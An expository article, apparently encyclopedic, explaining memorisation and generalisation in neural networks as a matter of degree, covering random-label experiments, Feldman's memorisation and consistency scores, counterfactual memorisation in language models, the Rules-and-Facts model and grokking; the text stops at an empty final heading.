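# Memorisation and generalisation in neural networks as a matter of degree

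## What it means to memorise and to generalise

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. After training, it can get an example right either by having stored it, which researchers call memorisation, or by having learned a pattern from other examples that also applies to this one, which they call generalisation. Learning theory long treated the two as rivals. Experiments since 2016 have made the simple form of that view hard to defend, and researchers now often write of a "spectrum" or "continuum" between them, though they use these terms for several different claims.

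### Training sets and test sets

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 tiny photographs, each belonging to one of ten classes, such as ships, frogs or trucks. The correct class for a photograph is its label. A network learns from 50,000 of the photographs, called the training set. The other 10,000 form the test set. They are held-out items, meaning the network never sees them in training, so its accuracy on them estimates how well it would do on new photographs of the same sort.

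The network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Even a small image network has more than a million. Training runs the calculation on some of the photographs and computes a loss, a number that grows as the network puts less probability on the right label. It then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats these steps many thousands of times. Language models learn the same way from text. Their basic task is to predict the next word or piece of a word, so the label is whatever came next. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used for comparing models.

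A network has memorised an item if its success on that item depends on the item, or a near-copy of it, having been in the training data. If the network were retrained without them, it would fail on that item. A network generalises when it uses patterns learned from other items to succeed on items that were not in the training data.

### Rules, exceptions and the past tense

*Exploring the Memorization-Generalization Continuum in Deep Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) opens with the usual illustration, English verbs. A lookup table that lists every verb a learner has met beside its past tense works equally well for "kiss" and "go", but it has no entry for an invented verb such as "bink". The rule "add -ed" gives "binked", but it also gives "goed". A learner can therefore use the rule to produce "kissed" but has to memorise "went".

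The past tense of "sing" breaks the rule, but "ring" and "spring" break it in the same way, and a speaker who knows this small family might well turn an invented verb "dring" into "drang". The patterns also conflict. "Need" and "beep" are regular but "meet", "feel" and "seek" are not, so a learner can't tell from the "ee" which past tense to expect. Children often say "went" correctly at first, switch to "goed" once they have heard enough regular verbs, and only later return to "went".

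Cognitive scientists have argued for forty years about how people learn the past tense of English verbs. Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, described a neural network that turned verb stems into past tenses with no explicit rule. It learned both regular and irregular verbs and made some of the same errors as children. Pinker and Prince (1988) published a rebuttal, and Pinker went on to develop a rival account in which speakers have two mechanisms, a memory for irregular forms and a symbolic rule that applies when they remember no such form. This dispute raised the question of whether one system can both follow a pattern and keep its exceptions. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) return to that question for modern networks in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*.

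The evidence from people is mixed. One patient with brain damage produced the right past tense for 69% of irregular verbs but only 20% of regular ones, which looks like a damaged rule alongside an intact memory. McClelland and Patterson (2002), in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, replied that the regular forms in that test ended in longer clusters of consonants and may have been harder to say. They also cited an experiment with the invented verb "frink". People tended to say "frank" when the context suggested something like drinking, but "frinked" became more likely when it suggested something like blinking. If people were applying a rule that ignores a verb's meaning, the context should not have made this difference.

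Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, found that most of the objections to the 1986 model do not apply to newer networks. However, *Are we there yet?* (2019) reported that such a network still captured fine distinctions between individual verbs poorly. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012), looking back after 25 years, thought it unclear which side had won the debate.

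Behaviour that fits a rule does not prove that a rule produced it, a lesson of the debate that matters well beyond verbs. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, tested this on GPT-J, an older language model whose training text is public. They invented adjectives and checked whether GPT-J preferred to turn them into nouns with "-ity" or "-ness". They then compared its choices with those of two simpler models fitted to words from the same text, one that extracts rules and one that compares a new word with stored words. All three turn "friquish" into "friquishness", so adjectives with regular endings like this one cannot show whether GPT-J relies on rules or on comparison with stored words.

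English is inconsistent in how it treats adjectives ending in "-ous" and "-ive", and on these the model that compares words with stored ones did better. For "-ous" it agreed with GPT-J 70.3% of the time, against 65.7% for the best rule-based version. For "-ive" the figures were 68.8% and 66.2%, a difference too small to count for much. I think the stronger evidence is Hofmann and colleagues' finding that, even where the pattern is regular, GPT-J's preferences shifted with how often particular words occurred, a sign that it tracks individual words.

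GPT-J's success on "friquish" counts as generalisation on either account, since the word did not appear in its training text. Storing examples therefore differs from memorising them in the strict sense, because a system can use stored examples to handle new ones. Chatterjee (2018), in *Learning and Memorization*, took this to an extreme by building a network entirely from small lookup tables. A single large table is useless on new images, but the network of small tables scored well above chance on them and came near to standard learning methods on several tasks.

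### Why theorists set the two against each other

The older view rested on a sound argument. A learning algorithm picks one function out of a class of possible functions. It can observe the error on the training set, but the error on new items is what matters, and the difference between the two is the generalisation gap. If the class contains only straight lines, few labellings of a hundred points can be fitted, so a fit is good evidence of a real pattern. But if the class contains curves flexible enough to pass through any hundred points, a perfect fit is certain in advance and is no evidence of a pattern.

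Theorists made this precise with measures of capacity, which is roughly the flexibility of a class. To compute one of them, Rademacher complexity, we label the training items by coin toss and find the function in the class that agrees with the most labels. If it agrees with k out of n, it scores 2k/n − 1, so half right is 0 and all right is 1. The complexity is the average score over many rounds of tossing. Training error is a trustworthy guide to error on new items when the complexity is near 0, because the class cannot fit noise. If the complexity is near 1, the class can fit anything, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee. This is the reasoning behind the saying, which Farné and colleagues quote, that "generalization begins where memorization ends".

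Zhang, Bengio and colleagues ran essentially this coin-tossing test on real networks in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016, usually cited by its 2017 conference date). They trained a version of the Inception image network with about 1.65 million parameters on CIFAR-10 in the normal way. It classified 100% of the training images and 85.75% of the test images correctly. Then they replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same network again with the same settings. It again reached 100% on the training set but scored 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing among ten classes would give.

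The random labels did not slow training much. On ImageNet, a far larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.20% of more than a million random labels.

The experiment weakened two obvious defences of the older view. Training reached functions that fit pure noise, which counts against the defence that it only ever reaches the simple functions in a huge class, making the class small in practice. The 85.75% came with two common forms of regularisation (devices that discourage complicated solutions) switched off, and switching both on raised it only to 89.05%, which counts against the defence that regularisation explains the generalisation.

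The experiment showed that low capacity could not explain why the networks generalised, but it did not refute any theorem. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that a learner needs low capacity to be guaranteed to generalise well whatever the data look like. A learner without that guarantee may still do well on the data it meets. Later research on benign overfitting (fitting wrong labels with little loss of accuracy on new items) and grokking (generalising long after the training set fits perfectly) starts from the lack of an explanation for the networks' generalisation.

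### A perfect fit is not yet memorisation

A model can score 100% on its training set without having memorised it. In a simple example from Jiang and colleagues, a straight line divides two well-separated clusters of points, one for each class. The line fits every training point, and it would have fitted any one of them just as well if that point had been left out of the training set.

The two Inception runs give a numerical example. Both networks fitted every training image. Test images come from the same collection as the training images, so test accuracy roughly estimates how often a network would have been right about a training image left out of training. With true labels, that was about 86 in 100, so only about 14 in 100 of the network's correct answers on training images depended on having seen the image in training. With random labels, about 90 in 100 did. These averages do not identify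 the images concerned, but they distinguish two networks with the same training accuracy.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) complain in their survey, *Memorization in deep learning*, that many papers use "memorization" to mean no more than learning or fitting. Their example is a measure that counts how often a language model correctly predicts the next word of its own training text, which they point out is just accuracy. A model that has learned English will finish many sentences correctly whether or not it was trained on them.

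### Four meanings of "spectrum"

In *SoK*, a survey of memorisation in language models, Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) define memorisation roughly as learning with only a little generalisation, and concede that nobody has drawn a clear line between the two. Their definition suggests a single scale from rote learning to understanding, an idea that combines at least four separate claims.

- (a) A model memorises some examples and generalises on others. A child may spell "ship" and "chin" by sound and know "yacht" by heart. The child's spelling as a whole is a mixture, even if no single word lies halfway.
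- (b) A single example can have partial support from others. Somebody who has seen hundreds of ordinary chairs and one or two rocking chairs will probably recognise the next rocking chair, though less surely than a kitchen chair. A throne made of swords gets almost no help from either.
- (c) A single answer can draw on both recall and rule. To multiply 48 by 7, most people remember that 7 times 8 is 56 and 7 times 4 is 28, and then follow a procedure for carrying and adding.
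- (d) A skill can reach a short or a long way from the training items. A person who learned to drive in one small car can manage a neighbour's car at once and a van with some care, but perhaps not an articulated lorry.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with only some of the labels randomised. The networks fitted every training set perfectly, and test error rose steadily as the share of random labels grew. This smooth curve supports (a) but leaves (b) open. Each label was either left alone or replaced at random, and changing the proportions of these two kinds of item would produce a smooth curve even if the network treated each item in an all-or-nothing way.

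For (b), researchers need a measurement on each example, such as the consistency score, which is the expected accuracy on that example of models trained without it. An intermediate score means that such models get the example right some of the time. Researchers cannot tell from correct answers alone how any one of these models arrives at its answer. Hartmann and colleagues imagine training documents which state that A is a student of B and that B is a professor at university X, but never that A studies at X. A model that names the right university may have inferred it from the two stored facts or made a lucky guess.

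Testing claim (c) therefore requires looking inside the model. *Reason to Rote* (2025) did this for language models that had memorised wrong answers in their training data, and found that the components that carried out the general computation also helped produce the memorised answers. This is evidence that, on the tasks studied, recall and a general rule can both contribute to the same answer. It is not evidence about how well the general computation would extend to unfamiliar problems.

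Distance, the subject of (d), needs its own tests, because a model can generalise without memorising and still fail on cases far from its training data. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) tested networks on Spanish verbs that were absent from training. The networks learned an irregular pattern, and they could not have succeeded by storing the test verbs. The paper also compared the networks' answers with existing answers from 107 native speakers on invented verbs, whose stems alternate in ways that those of real Spanish verbs do not. None of the networks extended the pattern as the speakers did.

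## Scoring how far one training example is memorised

To test whether networks memorise a particular training example, researchers can train many networks in the same way, some with the example and some without it, and compare how often each group gets it right. One network's answers cannot show whether it has memorised the example, because they come from only one training set.

### Two scores for the same comparison

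Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned this comparison into a number. The memorisation score of a training example is

P(right answer, with the example in the training set) − P(right answer, with the example left out).

The probabilities are over the randomness in training, such as a network's initial weights. Suppose that 98% of networks trained with a photograph of a bobsled label it correctly, and 35% of networks trained without it do. The photograph's score is 0.98 − 0.35 = 0.63. A more ordinary photograph of a bobsled might score 0.99 − 0.97 = 0.02, while one mislabelled "teapot" might score 0.95 − 0 = 0.95. Feldman suggests calling a label memorised when its score passes a fixed threshold, such as 0.5, so whether a label counts as memorised depends on the choice of threshold.

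Feldman also points out that the average score over a training set equals the generalisation gap in expectation. For the Inception network trained on true labels, this average is about 0.14.

The consistency score, or C-score, is the second of the two probabilities, and for the bobsled it is 0.35. Networks usually fit nearly all of their training images, so the first probability is close to 1 and the memorisation score is close to one minus the consistency score. For the bobsled, this approximation gives 0.65, against the true 0.63. It fails for examples that most networks can't learn even when trained on them. If 10% of networks get an example right with it in the training set and 5% without it, the memorisation score is only 0.05, but one minus the consistency score is 0.95.

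### Training thousands of networks on random subsets

Taken literally, the definition calls for a fresh batch of networks for every example. With 50,000 images and about 100 networks for each, that makes five million training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a way to use each network many times over:

1. Draw a random 70% of the training set and train a network on it.
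2. Repeat this a few thousand times, with a new random 70% each time.
3. For each image, divide the networks into those whose subset contained it and those whose subset did not.
4. Subtract the second group's accuracy on the image from the first group's.

Every network is thus a "with" network for 70% of the images and a "without" network for the other 30%. The consistency score uses only the "without" group. Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks for ImageNet, which gives each image about 1,400 "with" networks and 600 "without" networks. With that many, the sampling error for an image like the bobsled is about 0.02. They trained 4,000 networks each for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

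The scores differ slightly from a measure of memorisation in the full training set, because they describe networks trained on 70% of the data. Some images that look memorised at that size might look less so with the full set, which may contain more images like them. The estimates are otherwise stable. On CIFAR-100, a second batch of networks gave almost the same scores, and other network designs of similar accuracy gave similar ones.

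Feldman and Zhang tried to save computing time by training one network on all of CIFAR-100, keeping its internal features, and retraining only the last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster, but only 38 images scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 under full retraining. Most of the memorisation had happened in the earlier layers, which had already been trained on every image, so leaving an image out when retraining the last layer made little difference.

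### What high and low scores look like

Jiang and colleagues used the same method to rank images by consistency score in a paper published in 2021 under the new title *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*. For ImageNet, they trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the data. In most classes they found a large group of similar images with high scores, typically close-ups with the object in the centre, and a tail of rare or ambiguous ones. The length of this tail varies by class. Photographs of the yellow lady's slipper orchid are nearly all alike, while those labelled "projectile" have little in common.

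On the smaller collections, where training takes less compute, Jiang and colleagues varied the subset size from 10% to 90% of the data and averaged the results. The lowest-scoring images were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a burning forest or a fallen bottle. Even networks trained on 90% of the images usually got them wrong, sometimes more often than a random guess would, because the common patterns led them to the wrong answer, much as regular verbs lead children to say "goed".

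How early in training a network learns an example can substitute for the score, and it takes much less computation to measure. If many images need the same adjustment to the weights, each training step on one of them helps with the rest, so a network should learn regular images first. On CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.864 between learning speed and consistency score in the first version of their paper, and about 0.9 for the best such measure in the published version. This correlation isn't obvious in advance, because learning speed is measured on images in the training set and the consistency score on images outside it. When they replaced a quarter of the CIFAR-10 labels at random, more than 95% of the quarter of images that networks learned most slowly had replaced labels.

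### Why rare examples may be worth memorising

The most accurate networks memorise labels, which is puzzling if those labels are so often odd or wrong. Feldman's long-tail theory offers an explanation based on how often different kinds of example occur.

Each class is a mixture of subgroups. Pictures of birds, for example, show many species from different angles and in different surroundings. A few subgroups are common and many are rare; the rare ones form the "long tail". Feldman assumes that a learner often cannot label members of a subgroup correctly until it has trained on at least one of them. In a training set, many subgroups will have exactly one member.

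A single example like this may come from a subgroup that makes up about 1/n of all the data. New members of the subgroup will then appear at test time, and a learner that stored the example has a good chance of getting them right. Or the example may come from a subgroup so rare that no other member will ever appear, in which case storing it doesn't help. The training set contains one member of the subgroup either way, so the learner can't distinguish the two cases. Since storing a useless example does little harm and missing a useful one reduces accuracy, the best policy is to store them all.

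The same reasoning applies to some wrong labels. A learner can detect a mislabelled image among hundreds of similar, correctly labelled ones, and memorising the wrong label can do harm. But if the image is the only one of its kind, the learner has no better evidence than its label.

Feldman's theorem puts a price on ignoring these single examples. In its simplest form,

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of single examples that the learner gets wrong),

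where τ is the expected frequency of a subgroup, given that exactly one member of it appeared in the training set. Feldman works this out for a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 examples, τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. A learner that got all of these wrong would lose 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8 percentage points of accuracy. Feldman puts the loss at about 7 points with ten classes, presumably because a learner that guesses is still right a tenth of the time. The lowest achievable error in this case is about 15%, so the loss is large.

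If few subgroups have a frequency near 1/n, τ is negligible and so is the error added by not memorising. In the simplest model, a subgroup is a single point that recurs exactly. To extend the result to real photographs, Feldman must assume that a network's answer on one member of a subgroup tends to carry over to the others. He argues that this is likely for deep networks but does not prove it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to typical datasets.

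### Testing the theory by removing images

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory by deleting memorised images and retraining. About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, whereas removing the same number of images at random lowered it by about 2.6. The memorised images therefore contributed more to test accuracy than the average training image, even though they included the mislabelled ones.

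This comparison alone is weak support for the long-tail theory, which predicts specifically that a memorised image should help with the few test images that resemble it. Unusual images might instead help by improving the general pattern the network learns for a class, which would help slightly with each of many test images.

To check this, Feldman and Zhang measured the influence of each training image on each test image by applying the same subtraction to accuracy on the test image. They looked for pairs from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15. ImageNet contained 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test images, or 2.92% of the test set. For 1,298 of these test images, only one training image had an influence that large. CIFAR-100 had 1,015 pairs, involving 8.88% of its test set. MNIST, whose digits vary little,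 had only 35.

They then deleted every training image in a pair from CIFAR-100, at most 1,015 out of 50,000, and trained 100 new networks. Average test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. Almost all the benefit of these memorised images therefore went to the test images that resemble them, as the theory predicts.

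Where the influence was above 0.4, however, the training and test images were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. A network that succeeds on a test image because it stored a near-copy has memorised the answer, so these cases show a flaw in the dataset, not a benefit for generalisation. More than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and those pairs were similar but mostly not from the same series.

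Later work suggests that the benefit of memorisation depends on how well the training set covers each kind of image. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave every training image a random label as well as its real one, and added an output layer to predict the random label from the network's features. This layer can succeed only if the features identify individual images. They then penalised the network for having such features. On ImageNet the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, which seems to count against the theory. On CIFAR-100 it lowered accuracy, partly because of near-duplicates between the training and test sets. Most tellingly, when they deliberately made some ImageNet classes rare, the penalised network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images.

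Jiang and colleagues saw both effects in one dataset of photographed house numbers. Accuracy rose when they removed the images with the lowest consistency scores, most of which were mislabelled. After they had removed about 10,000, accuracy began to fall because they were now deleting rare but correctly labelled images.

The theory also has some support outside image recognition. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested it on language tasks, using a mathematical approximation of the effect of removing an example. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proposes that a model can also combine rare things it has memorised to handle new cases.

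### Counterfactual memorisation in text

A document has no single correct label, so *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) replaces the probability of a correct label with the share of a document's tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model predicts correctly from the text before them. The subtraction is otherwise the same, and the paper calls the result counterfactual memorisation.

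They trained 400 language models of about 112 million parameters on each of three collections of text. Each model was trained on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents, so for any given document, roughly 100 models were trained with it and 300 without. Among news articles, a press notice written entirely in capitals scored 0.65, and a report about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28. Two notices about stock options scored about 0.04. They differed in little more than the company's name and the numbers, so a model trained on one such notice can predict most of another.

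This is the main advantage over checking whether a model can reproduce a text, which mostly picks out passages repeated many times in the training data. Among some 38,000 news articles with at least one near-duplicate, the counterfactual memorisation score fell as the number of duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39. The hardest texts, many of them garbled or in foreign languages, also scored low, because even the models trained on them predicted them badly.

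Most documents were memorised slightly. The score never rose above 0.2 for 85% of the news articles, but it stayed below 0.1 throughout training for only 0.5%. However, these models were trained on their data 60 times, and large language models are usually trained on most of their text far fewer times.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, came closer to normal practice. They trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each on a random half of a large collection of web text, and tried to tell from a model's loss on a text whether that text had been in its half. After one pass over a training set of the usual size, the test ranked a text from the training set above one from outside it less than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Ten passes raised the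 figure for one model from 57% to 80%.

A detectable difference of this kind can be very small. Of the 1,000 texts that the test most confidently assigned to the training set of a 140-million-parameter model, 713 had been in it. Even for the one easiest to reproduce, someone would have had to prompt the model about 230,000 times for a 90% chance of getting the next 50 tokens word for word.

For larger models, researchers mostly try to avoid retraining. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) uses a method from economics to compare the change in a model's performance on texts it has just trained on with the change over the same period on texts it has not yet reached. In the Pythia models, a public series with up to 12 billion parameters, memorisation was stronger and lasted longer in the larger models. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language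 Models* (2025) estimates the missing "without" term from a model's loss on unseen strings that are about as common as the one in question. *TRAP* (2026) shows that two models trained on opposite halves of the data are enough to give an unbiased but noisy estimate for each example.

### What an average over networks leaves out

An image's memorisation score is the proportion of networks trained with the image that label it correctly, minus the proportion trained without it that do. If every network trained with the image labels it correctly, and half of those trained without it do too, the score is 0.5. This does not imply that any network has half-memorised the image, since each network labels it either correctly or incorrectly. The score is consistent with half the networks being able to learn a pattern that covers the image and the other half needing to store it outright. *Neural Representations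 Reveal Distinct Modes of Class Fitting in Residual Convolutional Networks* (2022) interprets the score this way, describing a value of 1.0 as an example "memorized in every training run".

Networks do differ from run to run, as this objection requires. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) trained many thousands of networks on CIFAR-10 with identical settings apart from the random seed. Some pairs differed by more than one percentage point in test accuracy. But after long training, the network that did best on one half of the test images did no better than average on the other half. Accuracy varied about as much as it would if each network's errors on different images were independent, with a separate probability of error for each image. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, found that networks trained on the same random labels from different starting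 points disagree about unseen images far more than networks trained on real labels do. In Hayes and colleagues' experiments, changing the random seed could reverse the verdict on whether a given text had been in the training data.

The random choice of training data can also produce intermediate scores, even for a program that either has an answer stored or doesn't. Imagine a program that only looks up stored answers. It labels an image correctly if its training set contained that image or a near-copy, and otherwise gets it wrong. Suppose we score it with random 70% subsets of the data. An image with no near-copy scores 1. If the image has one near-copy, about 70% of the subsets without the image still contain the copy, so the score is about 0.3. With two near-copies, it is about 0.09.

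This example also shows that a low score does not rule out memorisation, since the program only gets an image right by storing it or a near-copy. Becker and colleagues similarly argue that Feldman's score measures whether a network can generalise to an image from the rest of the data, and that it will be low for two near-identical images even if the network has stored both. On CIFAR-100, Feldman's score had almost no correlation (0.08) with how well their extra output layer predicted an image's random label. This does not show which measure is better, because theirs picks up any feature that identifies an image, even if the network does not need that feature to give the right answer.

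The scores do not always form a smooth spectrum. Becker and colleagues found that the distribution of Feldman's scores on CIFAR-100 has two peaks. Jiang and colleagues found that consistency scores on CIFAR-10 could bunch near the top or bottom of the scale when computed from subsets of a single size. The scores spread out more evenly when averaged over sizes, so some of the smoothness comes from the averaging.

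The scores are still good evidence that examples differ in how much support they get from the rest of the data. If 35% of networks trained without a picture of a rocking chair recognise it, and none trained without a picture of a throne of swords recognise that, the rocking chair has more support, whatever happens inside each network. A single model can also memorise part of a text document, such as the names in a news report, although the same question then arises for each name.

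Researchers can get a finer measurement by recording the probability a network gives to the right answer, not just whether it answers correctly. If training on an example raised that probability from 0.2 to 0.6 in every network, the all-or-nothing account of the networks' answers would be false. But a probability of 0.6 could come from a weak memory, a weak pattern or some of each. To tell these apart, researchers have to study individual networks, for instance by estimating how many bits a model holds about an item (its unintended memorisation) or by tracing how a network produces a random label that it can only have stored.

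## Networks that learn a rule and store its exceptions

With photographs and news articles, nobody knows in advance which labels follow a pattern and which a network can only store. Researchers can remove this uncertainty by generating most of the labels from a rule and choosing the rest at random. They then check how a single trained network does on each kind.

### The Rules-and-Facts model

Farné and colleagues built a version of this set-up that is simple enough to solve mathematically. Each input is a long list of random numbers, and each label is +1 or −1. With probability 1 − ε the label follows a rule: multiply the numbers by a fixed list of hidden weights, add up the results and take the sign. With probability ε the label is a coin toss, which stands for an isolated fact such as the name of a capital city. The learner sees the inputs and labels but isn't told which labels are facts.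 It gets two scores:

- The generalisation error is the share of new inputs on which the learner's answer differs from the rule's.
- The memorisation error is the share of facts in the training set that the learner gets wrong.

Suppose that ε = 0.1 and there are 1,000 training examples. About 100 of the labels are facts, but about 50 of these agree with the rule by chance, so only about 5% of all labels contradict it. A learner that had only the rule would have a generalisation error of 0. It would still get about half of the facts right by chance, so a memorisation error of 0.5 means no memorisation. A learner that stored every example and guessed on new inputs would have a memorisation error of 0 and a generalisation error of 0.5.

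To the learner, the facts are ordinary label noise. The difference lies in the scoring, which counts storing them as a success.

A linear learner, which computes a weighted sum just as the rule does, can't do well on both the rule and the facts. If its weights match the rule's, it gets half of the facts wrong, and changing the weights to fit more facts makes its answers to new inputs less accurate. Regularisation, here a penalty of strength λ on large weights, sets the balance between the two errors but can't make both small.

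### How spare capacity lets one function do both

Farné and colleagues then studied learners with spare capacity, called kernel methods. A kernel method answers by comparing an input x with every training input:

f(x) = w₁K(x, x₁) + w₂K(x, x₂) + … + wₙK(x, xₙ).

Training sets the weights w, and the kernel K is a function of the similarity ρ between two inputs. Identical inputs have ρ = 1 and unrelated ones have ρ near 0. A simple example is K = aρ + bρ².

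If each input has 10,000 numbers, the similarity between two unrelated inputs is typically about 0.01 in size, and its square is about 0.0001. The aρ part adds up many small similarities, which is enough to reproduce a weighted sum like the rule's. The bρ² part is close to zero unless x is one of the training inputs, so it can correct the answer for each training example while hardly changing it elsewhere. This lets the learner store a fact without damaging the rule.

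The choice of kernel, meaning the ratio of a to b, decides how well this works. For a learner that minimises squared error, Farné and colleagues derived the penalty that gives the best generalisation. With ε = 0.1 it comes to

λ = 0.94a − b, or zero if this is negative.

If b = 0.94a, the learner recalls every fact and generalises as well as any kernel of this type can, without a penalty. With a smaller b, it needs a penalty to generalise equally well, and the penalty makes it lose some facts. With a larger b, it keeps all the facts but applies the rule less accurately. The formula also shows that the private corrections provide some of the regularisation, since b and λ add up to the same total.

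Storing facts this way still raises the generalisation error. With ε = 0.1 and about 2.2 training examples for each number in an input, the best of these learners has an error of 20.8%, compared with 20.1% for an ideal statistician who cares only about the rule. The relative gap grows with more data. Once the dataset is large, making it four times larger halves the kernel method's error but cuts the ideal error to a quarter. It is an open question whether any network can learn at the ideal rate and also store the facts.

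Farné and colleagues also tested real images. They labelled cats and dogs from CIFAR-10 as +1 and −1, and added 1,228 photographs of cars with random labels, which made up a fifth of the training set. After training a network, they froze everything except its last layer and refitted that layer with penalties of different strengths. When the frozen features were random, the model with the penalty strength that worked best on new cats and dogs got a substantial share of the car labels wrong. It got fewer wrong with features learned by a two-layer network, and none wrong with features learned by a four-layer network.

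This test is easier than the mathematical model in one respect, because a network can distinguish cars from cats and dogs, and the rule for cats and dogs does not apply to cars. The result shows that learned features can support a rule alongside unrelated facts, but not alongside exceptions to that rule.

### When fitting noise does little harm

The kernel's private corrections show one way overfitting can be benign. They confine the noise to the places where it occurred, so answers to new items are hardly any worse. But as Farné and colleagues point out, the same model might do even better with a penalty that stops it from fitting the noise.

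Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained networks of increasing width on arithmetic problems, some with wrong answers. Test error rose until the networks were just large enough to fit all the wrong answers, then fell again in larger networks, a pattern known as double descent. Stronger regularisation moved the peak in test error to larger networks.

Storing exceptions can also hide that a network has learned the wrong rule. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues describe networks that learn a simple shortcut and then memorise the examples on which it fails. A network might, for instance, recognise cows by the grass around them and memorise the few training photographs of cows on beaches. It would fit the training set perfectly but fail on new photographs of cows on beaches. Bayat and colleagues propose checking how a model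 does on each example when that example is held out, and giving more weight to those where it does badly.

### Grokking

In 2022, Power and colleagues first reported grokking, the late jump from fitting the training data to generalising. The standard example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. A 97-hour clock has 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible sums. A network trained on half of them soon gets all its training sums right while doing no better than chance on the others. Much later, its accuracy on the others climbs steeply to nearly 100%.

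Researchers understand the final state of such a network unusually well. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, examined networks with one hidden layer of 500 neurons. Before grokking, a neuron's weights look irregular. Afterwards, plotted against the numbers 0 to 96, they form a wave. For the sum m + n, the network in effect gives each possible answer q a score equal to the average, over neurons, of

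cos(2πk(m + n − q)/97),

where the frequency k differs between neurons. If q is correct, m + n − q is a multiple of 97, so every cosine equals 1. If q is wrong, the cosines fall out of step and nearly cancel. The same weights work for every sum, whether or not it was in the training set.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) offers an explanation for why a network would replace an answer table that already fits its training data. It proposes that training builds two circuits, each a set of parts that together carry out one computation. The memorising circuit forms quickly, while the generalising circuit forms more slowly but can give equally confident answers with smaller weights. Many training methods include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This continues to favour the generalising circuit even after the training error has reached zero.

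The account also predicts that memorising is more efficient below some critical number of examples, because a memorising circuit has to grow with every example it stores and a generalising one does not. A network that has already grokked should therefore lose the rule if its training continues on a small enough subset of the data. The paper found this "ungrokking" in many arithmetic tasks, with test accuracy often falling to nearly 0%.

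Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Doshi and colleagues' networks could generalise almost perfectly without it. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) argues that the data distribution determines which solutions training can settle into. The accuracy curve can also be misleading. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports cases of "fake grokking", in which test accuracy rises late but the expected generalising circuit never forms.

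### Wrong sums in the training set

Doshi and colleagues combined grokking with label noise. In their main example they replaced 35% of the training answers at random, so the network had about 1,600 wrong sums to fit. Networks ended up in one of several regimes, depending on the share of wrong answers, the amount of data and the regularisation. The table gives the boundaries for 35% noise.

| Regime | Accuracy on new sums | Accuracy on training labels | Wrong labels |
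|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | at least 90% | at least 90% | nearly all stored |
| Partial inversion | at least 90% | 70% to 90% | some stored |
| Full inversion | at least 90% | below 70% | almost none stored |
| Memorisation only | below 90% | at least 90% | nearly all stored |

"Inversion" means that the network does better on new sums than on its training set. When it does not store a wrong label, it gives the true answer, which counts as an error on the training set. In the main example, a network trained without weight decay reached coexistence, moderate weight decay gave partial inversion, and three times as much gave full inversion. Slightly more than that shrank the weights so far that the network lost the rule as well. The memorisation-only regime appeared when the training set had too many wrong labels or too few sums.

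The share of wrong labels that a network stores can therefore vary by degrees, even if it stores each label fully or not at all.

To find the neurons responsible, Doshi and colleagues measured how close each neuron's weights came to a single pure wave. In the coexistence regime, the neurons fell into two groups, one with clean waves and one without. The researchers then removed neurons one at a time. When they started with the least wave-like, the network stopped reproducing the wrong labels but stayed accurate on new sums. When they started with the most wave-like, it lost its accuracy on new sums but still reproduced the wrong labels. Each ability could fail without the other, which is strong evidence that different neurons supported them.

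### Finding the rule under 80% noise

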